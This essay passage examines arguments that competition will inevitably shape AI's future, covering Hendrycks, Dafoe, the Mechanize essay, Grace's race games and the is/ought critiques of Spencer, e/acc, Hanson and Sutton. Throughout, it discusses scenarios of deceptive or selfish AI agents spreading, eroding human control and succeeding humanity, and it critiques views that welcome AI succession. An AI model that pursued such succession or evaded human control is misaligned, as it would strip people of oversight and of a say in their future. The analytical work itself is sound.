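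He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton live in water that is much the same everywhere and compete fiercely for light, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that uses more energy for one ability has less for others, which encourages specialists. And when one species becomes very common, others benefit from evolving ways to exploit or resist it, so its advantage shrinks. This is a good reply to the fear of a uniform future, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, whose imagined society of modules could be as varied as plankton without anyone in it being conscious.

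Millidge lists conditions under which competition should favour values that we would recognise:

- Many agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from trade and other cooperation.
- Cheating is possible, but others can detect and punish it.
- Agents meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
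- They cannot calculate the best moment to betray someone in every case, so they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

AI systems may meet some of these conditions better than humans do, since they could have longer memories, exchange information far more quickly and perhaps read one another's thoughts. Millidge thinks they might cooperate so closely that they merge into much larger minds. But the same abilities could remove the need for human-like values. Systems would not need trust if they could always see a betrayal coming, or a rule against betrayal if they could work out each time whether it would benefit them. Large gaps in power would also end the balance that makes coalitions effective.

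Commenters on the talk objected that he had explained cooperation but not friendship. One compared a learned habit of cooperating to a child's habit of asking its parents for lifts, which disappears soon after the child no longer needs them, whereas a good friend would not drop you so quickly. Another pointed out that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead.

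Millidge largely accepted this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but does not do so systematically. He also said that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans. His argument therefore weakens the assumption behind Assadi's bound, but it does not show that the future will be good. If his conditions held, competition could shape the future without leading to an outcome that almost no one would have chosen.

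### Attack, transmission and waste

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the distant future, such as whether attack or defence will be stronger. A patient civilisation has to stop competing at some point to enjoy what it has gained. If attackers have the advantage, it can never safely stop, and an aggressive neighbour can force it to keep arming for ever.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will be stronger than attack at perhaps 80%, and estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. This seems to assume that locusts take everything if attack is stronger and nothing if defence is stronger. The second assumption is too optimistic, because even a perfect defence protects only what a civilisation already holds, and faster settlers could still reach unclaimed galaxies first. Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people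 tell him that defence will win in space. Assadi considers the question open, but notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so that none can affect another.

Patience also requires values to survive until the time comes to act on them. If each generation of successors had a one in 1,000 chance of abandoning the original values, only 37% of lineages would still hold them after 1,000 generations. At one in a million, 99.9% would. Software can copy itself that accurately, but successors also learn, improve themselves and encounter new ideas. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict all the effects of such changes without banning change altogether. He suggests that an upload could leave a copy of itself in charge, with the power to reverse any change the original would have rejected.

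Distance makes such supervision harder. Millidge points out that a civilisation could exchange only a few messages with a probe billions of light-years away, and might prefer not to send the probe if it expected the probe's values to change. A rival that did not mind such changes would then settle the distant galaxies instead. How reliably a patient civilisation can pass on its values therefore affects how much territory it can claim, as well as what it does with that territory.

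How much the race destroys also matters. Hanson compared the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks standing. His settlers want only resources that support rapid growth, so they may leave most of a star's light and mass unused. He used this to explain how a wave of alien settlers could have passed long ago and still left the untouched stars that astronomers see. Slower settlers with other values might live on what remained, though he did not model them in detail.

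Locusts could do far more damage if burning entire galaxies made expansion even slightly faster. A civilisation that wanted to use its galaxies would stop burning them once there was nothing left to race for, so the last galaxies it reached would survive. Locusts would burn those too, so the total loss depends heavily on how much of the frontier they hold when the race ends.

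## From a pressure to an inevitable outcome

The locusts burn their galaxies only if nobody restrains them. Predictions about competition in the near future have a similar condition, which writers often state once and then omit. "If competition continues unchecked, deceptive systems will spread" becomes "deceptive systems will spread". The shorter claim depends on an extra assumption, or bridge premise, that competition will continue unchecked, which evidence about selection cannot establish.

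This gap is easy to miss because "inevitable" can mean either that an outcome must follow from certain assumptions or that it must happen. A falling glass will inevitably hit the floor if nobody catches it, but somebody may catch it. Likewise, in the earlier example of deceptive and candid systems, deception was certain to take over at one correction rate and certain to die out at another. Neither result gave any reason to expect one rate rather than the other.

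### Hendrycks's wording

Hendrycks writes on a lecture slide that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection". Misalignment here means that a system's aims differ from what people want. The phrase "given natural selection" makes the claim conditional. But in the next line he drops the condition and writes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

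The slides also change the strength of the main premise. The opening claim is that natural selection "will dominate" the choice of the most influential AI systems, but the premise on the next slide is only that it "may be" a dominant force. Because that premise is about what may happen, it cannot support a conclusion about what will. If selection had a 60% chance of dominating, and always produced selfish systems when it did, the argument would support a 60% chance of selfish systems by that route.

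The "inevitable" misalignment is also milder than it sounds. Hendrycks says that his argument is about the degree of misalignment, unlike the view that any misalignment leads to doom. Some misalignment may be inevitable, as some crime is in a large city, but that leaves open how much there will be.

In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks introduces two fictional stories, "one optimistic, the other realistic". In the optimistic one, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence. Its researchers are all trustworthy, and power does not corrupt them. They sell the algorithm so cheaply that hardly anyone bothers to build a rival. In the "realistic" one, firms hand control to lawless agents, though he later calls this story speculative and "far from certain".

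Presenting only these two stories may mislead readers more than the word "realistic" does. One describes unchecked competition, and the other describes a monopoly run by exceptionally virtuous people, which Hendrycks rightly considers highly improbable. Readers who reject the monopoly story may conclude that only unchecked competition is left, although firms could also compete under inspections and liability laws, or lose customers when their agents misbehave.

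Hendrycks himself does not treat the outcome as fixed. He grants that "unprecedented" coordination could thwart selection, and he devotes a large part of the paper to countermeasures, which are worth proposing only if they might work. His flat statements about what "will" happen are therefore best read as warnings about what will happen unless countermeasures succeed. The word "unprecedented" suggests that he thinks the necessary coordination is unlikely. He may be right, but that is a forecast about politics and needs its own evidence.

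### When competition overrides choice

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has offered some of that evidence. In his doctoral research and a 2015 article, he asked who, if anyone, controls technological change. He explained his answer in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Scholars had been divided over the question for decades. Some, such as Langdon Winner, wrote about technology as if it were a force with its own direction. Later scholars, known as social constructivists, studied how inventions such as the bicycle developed and found people arguing over rival designs, many of which were abandoned. Dafoe noticed that researchers who study daily decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find determinism. He thinks the long-run patterns are real even though they are invisible up close. People can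 observe a pattern long before they can explain it, as they did with the tides and the moon.

Dafoe explains the patterns by competition. Critics of determinism have long argued that technology merely opens a door, and he replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology at first. But if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. This pressure grows with the scale of what people want to do. One person can build almost anything, but a way of life that spreads across a country needs money, and for most of history it also had to survive the neighbours' armies.

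Japan is Dafoe's clearest case. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Some gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, so Dafoe goes too far when he says that the Japanese forgot the technology, but Japan did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to open the country to trade. Dafoe says that Perry demonstrated his cannons and handed out white flags so that the Japanese could ask him to stop firing. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

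In a gentler example, drawn from the historian Thomas Hughes, Dafoe says that Britain long preferred local power stations, which suited its attachment to local government, until the extra cost became excessive and it turned to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had authorised the grid in 1926, and most of it was running by the mid-1930s. Britain could keep to its preference for decades because the extra cost was modest.

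These cases support a claim with three conditions: adopting the technology must bring a real advantage, the pressure must be able to reach those who refuse, and it must have enough time to do so. The sea kept the pressure away from Japan for two centuries. That delay may be a detail to a historian asking whether Japan would ever industrialise, but it mattered to the people who lived there, about eight generations of them.

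Dafoe also says that military competition has declined a great deal and that the world now shares much more of a common culture, both of which can weaken the pressure. But national security still has great force in domestic politics. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, likewise argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They trace the amount of competition among states to the structure of the international system, so the pressure can change when relations between states change.

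The theory also does not always predict that safety will erode. Dafoe points out that AI assistants would be poor products if they did not do what users wanted, so the market already pushes companies to make them controllable. He suggests that without researchers motivated by safety, some of the main techniques for this might have arrived perhaps two years later. If so, safety researchers may achieve less than they think, because companies would have done some of their work anyway. But this competitive pressure pushes in the opposite direction from the one Hendrycks describes, at least for faults that customers notice.

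Dafoe still thinks individuals can influence what happens. He left academia for DeepMind partly because he thinks that, at pivotal moments, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of decision-makers. He wants people to put their efforts where competition will not undo them.

### The case that the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely are inevitable. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

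The first piece of evidence for inevitability is that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Such cases show that an invention rarely depends on one inventor, but nobody was trying to stop the telephone or cheap aluminium, so they don't show that a ban would fail.

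They also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, rectangular street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although the Aztecs' ancestors and his own had been separated for more than 10,000 years. This is good evidence that similar problems lead to similar solutions. But the Spanish and the Aztecs still had different gods, languages and customs, and many fears about AI concern differences in such details. Two countries might both hand their accounting to AI agents, but one country's agents might report fraud while the other's conceal it. Even if full automation were inevitable, the AI agents might not inevitably be selfish or deceptive.

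The most direct evidence about restraint comes from failed attempts to restrict a technology or its effects. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. In each case, one person could carry the knowledge across a border. A finished AI model is just as portable, but training a leading one takes many specialised chips, which are harder to hide.

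Barnett and colleagues know that some efforts to prevent a technology have succeeded. To account for this, they argue that such efforts will fail when the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Nuclear power does not meet this condition because coal, gas and hydroelectricity can do the same job at a similar cost, and human cloning does not because any competitive benefit would take decades to appear. Nuclear weapons do meet it, and many countries built them.

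This condition makes the claim much more plausible. But it could become circular if people judged a technology's advantages only after seeing whether restraint had worked. Using the claim as a forecast requires estimating those advantages beforehand.

Barnett and colleagues expect the pressure to adopt AI to be overwhelming. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to operate it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They infer that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind.

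Few AI safety proposals, however, ask a nation to refuse AI altogether, so the advantage that matters is often that of unrestricted AI over restricted AI. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and one grows at 10% a year thanks to AI while the other, without AI, grows at 3%. After 30 years, the first will be about seven times as rich as the second. If the second country instead uses AI but requires safety checks that reduce its growth from 10% to 9.9%, it will be less than 3% poorer than the first after 30 years. The pressure to abandon the checks would be real, but a country might resist it for a long time, as Britain did with its local power stations.

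Barnett and colleagues conclude that people should accelerate full automation, because they think it is coming anyway and its benefits will probably far exceed its downsides. They also invite software engineers to apply for jobs. The main downside they discuss is that human labour would lose its importance. They do not weigh the possibility that people lose control of AI systems.

The advice also assumes that people can choose when automation arrives. The expected benefits include medical cures that could extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and these matter more if they come sooner. But if engineers can speed up automation, legislators may be able to slow it down, and Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can cause delay. Even if automation is inevitable, there is still a good deal to decide, and a few extra years could be valuable if developers used them to learn how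 to control the systems.

Jan Kulveit, replying to the essay, objects that it ignores the possibility that humanity's capacity to act as a whole could change. Humanity is not very coordinated now, but Kulveit sees a trend towards a more deliberate civilisation, which could choose its path through the available technologies. This trend might stall, but an argument that the future is fixed has to rule out the possibility that it continues. The historical cases cannot do that, because they come from periods when global coordination was weaker or impossible.

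Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, reads the essay as advice to join a change you cannot stop, and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. Dafoe considers this idea important but difficult to apply, because somebody has to spot two workable paths before others in the market do, predict where each would lead, and persuade people with money to take the better one. He thinks the seat belt could have been ready before the car, but such clear cases are probably rare.

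### Technologies that people held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) disputes the idea that restraint would be radical or unheard of. It lists technologies that people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, even though Grace guesses that these technologies have substantial economic value. Because their value is a guess, the table shows what a country or company might have gained by ignoring the restraint in some of the main examples.

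| Technology | Restraint | Likely gain from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines against strep A bacteria | The US regulator banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Many lives saved and some sales, but little power over rivals |
| Human cloning and genetic modification | Few researchers pursue them, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes | Possibly large, but only after decades |
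| Nuclear power | Many countries restrict it heavily | More electricity, which other sources can also supply |
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | Governments and scientists have moved very slowly | A cooler climate, which rivals would share |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different sources) | Researchers paused their work, then agreed to guidelines that prohibited some experiments | A lead of a few years in a field that later became very valuable |
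| Nuclear weapons | Most countries have never built them | Great military power almost at once |

Most of these technologies would not have given a defector a quick, overwhelming advantage, so these examples do not refute Barnett and colleagues' argument. The ban on strep A vaccines was strikingly cautious, given that the disease killed about 500,000 people a year, but no country could have used the vaccine to dominate the others.

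Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for both sides. Their military value was obvious, and the strongest powers built them, as the Mechanize argument predicts. Yet only nine countries have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Many of the other countries rely on a nuclear-armed ally as a kind of substitute. Grace also lists biological and chemical weapons, but adds that they may not be very useful.

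None of these examples shows every country permanently giving up a technology that offered an immediate and decisive advantage, so it would be new for the whole world to renounce advanced AI forever while it offered one. But many outcomes lie between universal renunciation and unrestricted use. The DNA researchers, for example, changed how people did the work without giving it up. Most selection-pressure arguments about AI concern which kinds of system spread, so similar restraint could be enough to prove them wrong.

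The list may also understate how often people hold back. An abandoned project leaves few traces, and nobody can measure the value of a product that was never made. But when people abandoned a technology because it was useless, their decision can look like restraint.

Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people think, even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. This example is better evidence against a general law about economic forces than against a prediction about AI, since investors have plainly noticed that AI is valuable.

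She also suspects that some people habitually treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. They assume that a pause that cannot last forever will last no time at all, and that a regulation that would miss some dangerous projects is worthless. In the same way, they treat a selection pressure of unknown strength as if it made the outcome certain.

### How belief in a race can help cause one

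Much of the case for inevitability rests on competition. A government or company that would prefer to wait may build powerful AI anyway because it expects its rivals to. Grace uses a simple game to show when this makes sense. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and each can build a powerful AI at a cost of one unit. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. But if either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose their ten units. The table gives one player's average gain or loss.

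| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |

If the rival builds, a player does better to build too, because it then loses six units instead of ten. If the rival holds back, the player does better to hold back. The outcome is therefore stable whether both build or both hold back, though holding back is much better for everyone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

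A little suspicion is enough to start the race. With these payoffs, a player should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. Suppose each player puts that chance at 30%. It would then lose three units on average by holding back and two and a half by building, so both build. They do so even though each thought the other would probably wait, and would have been content to wait itself if it had been sure of that.

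Expectations about the rival matter in this game only when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and above it, building never is. Grace notes that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, which would make the game an ordinary arms race. But the payoffs are invented, and they make a disaster no worse than losing to the rival. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of ten, building alone would be the better choice only when the chance of disaster was below about 8%. The survey estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so expectations may or may not be decisive in the real situation.

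Speeding up may be a mistake even against a rival that is certainly racing. In one of Grace's more detailed models, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. A player that puts all its effort into safety cannot win, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work. This is the player's best choice in the model, because a somewhat safer victory for the rival is worth more to the player than an even chance of an unsafe victory of its own. The result depends on the rival using the safety research.

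Expectations can matter, so the way people talk about AI can matter too. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. Possible dangers include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also explore other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. They acknowledge that race language partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its aim to lead the world in AI.

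In 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". A leader who believes this and hears a rival say it has good reason to hurry, even if the claim is false. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, warned that thinking of AI development as an arms race gets the risks wrong and creates significant new ones.

An unconfirmed belief about a rival can lead to a project as large as the one that built the atomic bomb. Scientists in Britain and the United States pressed for a bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had decided against a full-scale programme by 1942. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but the American project was far advanced by then and continued.

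Grace thinks the idea of a race spreads easily because it reduces billions of people with varied interests to "us" and "them", and because pessimism about the enemy feels realistic. But the race also has a basis in incentives, because in the game a player that waits while its rival builds gets the worst result. Denying that there is a race would therefore not be enough to make waiting safe. Each side would also need good evidence about what the other was doing.

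### Testing a claim of inevitability

When someone says that an outcome is inevitable, readers can ask what condition it depends on, how likely that condition is, and who could change it. Assadi's lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future shows how to answer the first two questions, because Assadi states the conditions and asks readers to estimate how likely they are.

The same method works for the claim that lawless agents will spread. Let X be the spread of those agents, and let C be the condition that nobody checks the competition effectively. Then

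P(X) = P(X if C) × P(C) + P(X if not C) × P(not C)

Suppose the agents have a 90% chance of spreading under unchecked competition and a 20% chance otherwise, and that competition has a 60% chance of going unchecked. The overall chance that they spread is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62, or 62%. A writer who forgot that the 90% figure assumes unchecked competition would report it as the overall chance. Even if the agents were certain to spread under unchecked competition, the overall chance would reach 99% only if competition had an almost 99% chance of going unchecked.

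The condition also has to be specific enough to check. "Unchecked" might mean that fines for AI misconduct stay below the profits from it, or that buyers cannot find out what instructions an agent has, and these have different probabilities. The Mechanize essay's condition is that unrestricted automation brings a quick and overwhelming advantage over restricted automation. Economists could begin to test that by comparing firms or countries with different rules.

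The last question matters because the probability of the condition can depend on what people do. In the example, a law that reduced the chance of unchecked competition from 60% to 30% would lower the chance that lawless agents spread from 62% to 41%. The 62% forecast could have been reasonable before the law passed, but it would have been a poor reason to reject the law.

When people say that nobody can change the condition, they often mean that their own group cannot. Grace gives the example of Americans who say that the United States would restrain AI if China did not press ahead. If they are right about the United States, China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the Americans to agree.

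## From what wins to what is acceptable

Suppose a forecast about AI is right, and lawless agents take over and nobody stops them. We still can't conclude from the forecast whether that outcome is acceptable, because it contains no moral premise. Writers who approve of what competition produces often rely on such a premise without stating it.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, gives a compact example. In the summary of a talk called *The future of AI*, he suggests seeing AI as a major stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". Written out in full, the argument is:

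1. AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe.
2. People should embrace whatever is inevitable.
3. So people should embrace AI.

Sutton's sentence leaves out the claim that people should embrace whatever is inevitable. Adding that claim makes the argument valid, but the claim is hard to believe. Astronomers expect the ageing Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody thinks this is a reason to welcome it. A defender of the conclusion needs a better premise. Writers on AI have suggested that whatever survives competition tends to be good, that AI systems are our heirs, and that nobody has a right to control the future.

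### Hume on "is" and "ought"

The demand for such a premise goes back to the philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that moral writers would reason about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thought it mattered a great deal because "ought" expresses a new relation that the writer has to explain.

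Philosophers disagree about how much Hume meant by this. According to Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, he seems to have meant that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words. Qu's *Laying Down Hume's Law* reports that some interpreters think Hume only raised difficulties a writer could overcome, but argues that Hume ruled out every kind of inference from "is" to "ought". On any of these readings, a writer who moves from what wins to what is acceptable has to explain that step.

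Facts about selection can still matter morally. If competition makes deceptive systems common, and deceiving people harms them, we have a reason to object to that competition. That reason depends on both the fact about competition and the moral premise about harm.

### Spencer's evolutionary ethics

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", tried to connect ethics to evolution in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He called conduct more evolved when it did more to preserve and extend life, including the lives of one's children and neighbours. He thought such conduct could develop fully only in peaceful societies whose members helped one another. He wrote that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative, so he was not praising ruthlessness.

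Spencer also accepted that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. He then argued that evolution favours what is good, because it favours more life and life is pleasant on the whole. The modern claim that fitness tracks welfare has the same structure.

### Huxley's reply

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had defended Darwin's theory for decades when he attacked this use of it in an 1893 lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He agreed that people's moral feelings had evolved but pointed out that their immoral feelings had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Evolution might explain how we came to have both kinds of feeling, but it gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other.

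He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae, which would then survive in place of the living things people value.

Huxley also claimed that ethical progress depends on combating selection, and that societies should try to make as many people as possible fit to survive instead of letting the strongest tread down the rest. His claim that selection must be combated is more doubtful than his point about the thief. The philosopher John Dewey replied in an 1898 essay, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that a society's laws and habits are part of the environment to which its members must adapt. Where customers shun cheats, for example, an honest shopkeeper is fitter than a dishonest one, so protecting honesty doesn't require combating selection.

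Dewey's version of the bridge premise is better than Spencer's because it explains why fitness and goodness might coincide. But they coincide only as far as society rewards the right things. Slave plantations, for example, rewarded brutal overseers. Likewise, AI systems that adapt to what customers and regulators reward will be good only to the extent that those rewards favor good behavior.

### Moore's reply

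The philosopher G. E. Moore examined Spencer's reasoning more closely in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in non-moral terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he accused anyone who denied this of the "naturalistic fallacy". A person can know that some conduct is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good, which suggests that "more evolved" and "good" don't mean the same thing.

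Moore complained that Spencer argued at length that certain conduct was more evolved and then claimed to have shown that it was better. Some of Spencer's contemporaries made a cruder version of this mistake. They took the European conquest of North America as evidence that a "higher" race outlives a "lower" one, but it showed only which side could kill the other more easily.

Spencer's appeal to pleasure fails because more life does not always mean more pleasure. Suppose one society has a thousand people, each with a surplus of ten units of pleasure over pain, and another has five thousand people, each with a surplus of one. The second society contains five times as much life but only half as much net pleasure. If pleasure is the only good, the smaller society is better, even if the larger one would win a war between them.

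Moore thought someone could hold, without committing a fallacy, that evolution has brought progress, or that more evolved things are usually better and evolution is therefore a useful guide. But they would have to know what is good before checking whether evolution produces it. Moore also warned that past progress is not a law of nature. It happened because conditions were favourable, and under other conditions the same natural laws could produce decline.

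### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. One of its founding texts is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by a writer using the name Beff Jezos. Jezos starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter adapts to an outside source of energy, and infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. Jezos treats life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this, and urges people to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up.

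A reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who can treat a patient's cancer but declines to. The doctor says the universe wills her death so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. He may be right that her body would feed them, but that gives him no reason to let her die.

Heat output is also the wrong measure of how much good something does. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat and a strong electric heater gives off 2,000, but the heater does not do twenty times as much good. The notes avoid the conclusion that it does by saying that civilisation should turn energy into "utility". But thermodynamics does not measure utility, so the moral standard has to come from somewhere else.

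The notes also make a more ordinary case for markets. Regulators have only crude models of a chaotic economy, so many independent experiments will find useful things that a central planner would miss. The bridge premise is that what succeeds in a free market usually benefits people. This is often true, but it fails when the harm falls on outsiders, as with New York's lenient emissions tests. The notes cite Fisher's theorem in support, but the theorem concerns average fitness, which can rise because deceptive systems are spreading.

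The notes also claim that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because conscious systems would outcompete it. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a reply to the movement, identifies this as a central point of disagreement. If the claim is false, competition could produce a future in which nobody is better or worse off, because nobody experiences anything. The notes suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale, but they give no evidence that it helps a system compete. Bostrom's networks of unconscious modules would win because they use fewer resources.

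Conscious winners could also be miserable. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to work harder because they enjoy their work more or because they are more afraid of doing it badly. If joy and fear raised output equally, selection would not favour either, although the difference would matter a great deal to the minds.

The notes' final argument is that we would not exist if every species in our ancestry had feared its own offshoots. That gives us good reason to be glad our ancestors did not stop us. But any successor that values its own existence could say the same about the process that produced it, even if that process wiped out everyone else. So we cannot use the winners' approval to tell a good outcome from a bad one.

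### How closely fitness tracks value

Assadi avoids the opposite error of treating an evolutionary future as bad by definition. Evolution produced much of today's world, which contains many good things. But fitness and desirability are different properties, and it would be strange to assume without argument that they correlate perfectly.

Even a fairly strong correlation between fitness and goodness could leave a large loss. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, both qualities follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.5. The fittest future would on average be better than about 95% of the others, but only half as far above the mean as the best one. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on how much better the best future is. Assadi thinks it could be many times better than a merely good one. If so, competition could produce a pleasant world and still waste most of what was possible.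 Allan Dafoe calls such a loss "value erosion".

Hanson, the economist who described interstellar settlers using their whole surplus to travel faster, takes a more favourable view of competition. He notes that it has shaped life on Earth for about four billion years, and thinks that creatures with brains have mostly had lives worth living. He accepts that competition will change his descendants' values and considers a moderate amount of change acceptable. He also thinks competition protects large systems from decay, and fears they would decay under a single world authority.

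Moore allowed this kind of argument, because it says that competition has in fact produced good results rather than defining good results as whatever competition produces. It depends on a judgement about the lives concerned. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two become breeding adults. If even a small part of the rest can suffer before they die, the average life may be much worse than one would guess from the survivors. The record is also weaker evidence about software, because it comes from animals that could not copy themselves at will.

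### AI systems as heirs

Hanson also argues, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and that people who fear AI are wrongly treating it like an alien invasion. He uses "genes" for anything that shapes the behaviour of a person and that person's descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least the last 10,000 years. On this view, human genes will survive if people give AIs their love of music, law and liberty, and those AIs pass it on to the AIs they build. Hanson therefore considers the evolved instincts that make people fight their own descendants a mistake, because natural selection does not "approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones.

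*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson fails to distinguish genes from memes, the units of culture that spread by imitation. Hanson replies to this kind of criticism in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, where he says he is using "descendant" literally, as a technical term. In his general version of Darwin's theory, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier thing and was caused by it, so a novel can be a descendant of its author. Even a pebble that you set moving by kicking another pebble counts as a descendant, though he considers it a nearly worthless one.

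If pebbles count as descendants, being a descendant is not enough reason for anyone to be loyal to something. A reader made this point by asking why people should care about AI descendants. Many people care about their biological children, but calling software a "descendant" does not extend that concern to it. The bridge premise has to be that people should care about whatever carries on their traits, and facts about natural selection cannot establish that. Selection has also favoured infanticide in lions, and few people would take that as guidance on how to act.

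Hanson argues that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most features from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to spread widely in many circumstances. By this standard, an AI system that pushed human children aside would rank poorly. Calling AI systems descendants does not show that they will meet the standard, so people would still have reason to examine and influence them before giving them power.

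Hanson supports his view with the analogy of banning anyone from leaving the Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. He thinks this would be a mistake, since the people in space do not exist yet and would be descendants too. But someone can worry about a future conflict without feeling hostile to one side, and might reasonably ask what weapons the settlers plan to take. AI systems may also gain power while people now living are still alive, and would then compete with those people as well as succeed them.

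"Mind children" can also mean quite different things. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley host who told his guests that they were the last generation that would have to think about biological reproduction, since people could upload their minds instead. A faithful upload of a person would have a far stronger claim to be an heir than a program that had only learned from human writing.

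### Sutton and control over the future

Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no authority can speak for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI systems or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us.

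He encourages people to see this as a success. He says that from the point of view of the universe, the great stages so far are stars, planets and life, and life is now giving rise to things that intelligent beings design and understand. He thinks people can choose to regard AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. But if people have this choice, the inevitability of succession cannot settle which view they should take.

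Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes. This does not fit easily with NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, which reports that he called the arrival of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". If some possible successions are bad, people have a reason to try to avoid those.

His best reason for not trying too hard is that people who want different futures would end up fighting if they each tried to control what happens. In the interview he warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. He prefers that people pursue goals in their own lives, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead of a common purpose.

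This is a sensible warning against central planning, but it does not favour letting AI development run its course. A company that builds a superintelligent system also steers the future, and it decides for billions of people who have not agreed. If controlling the future is illegitimate, so is this. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which would rule out many routes to succession.

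He also said that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. That may be true, but it does not follow that they should have little influence over AI.

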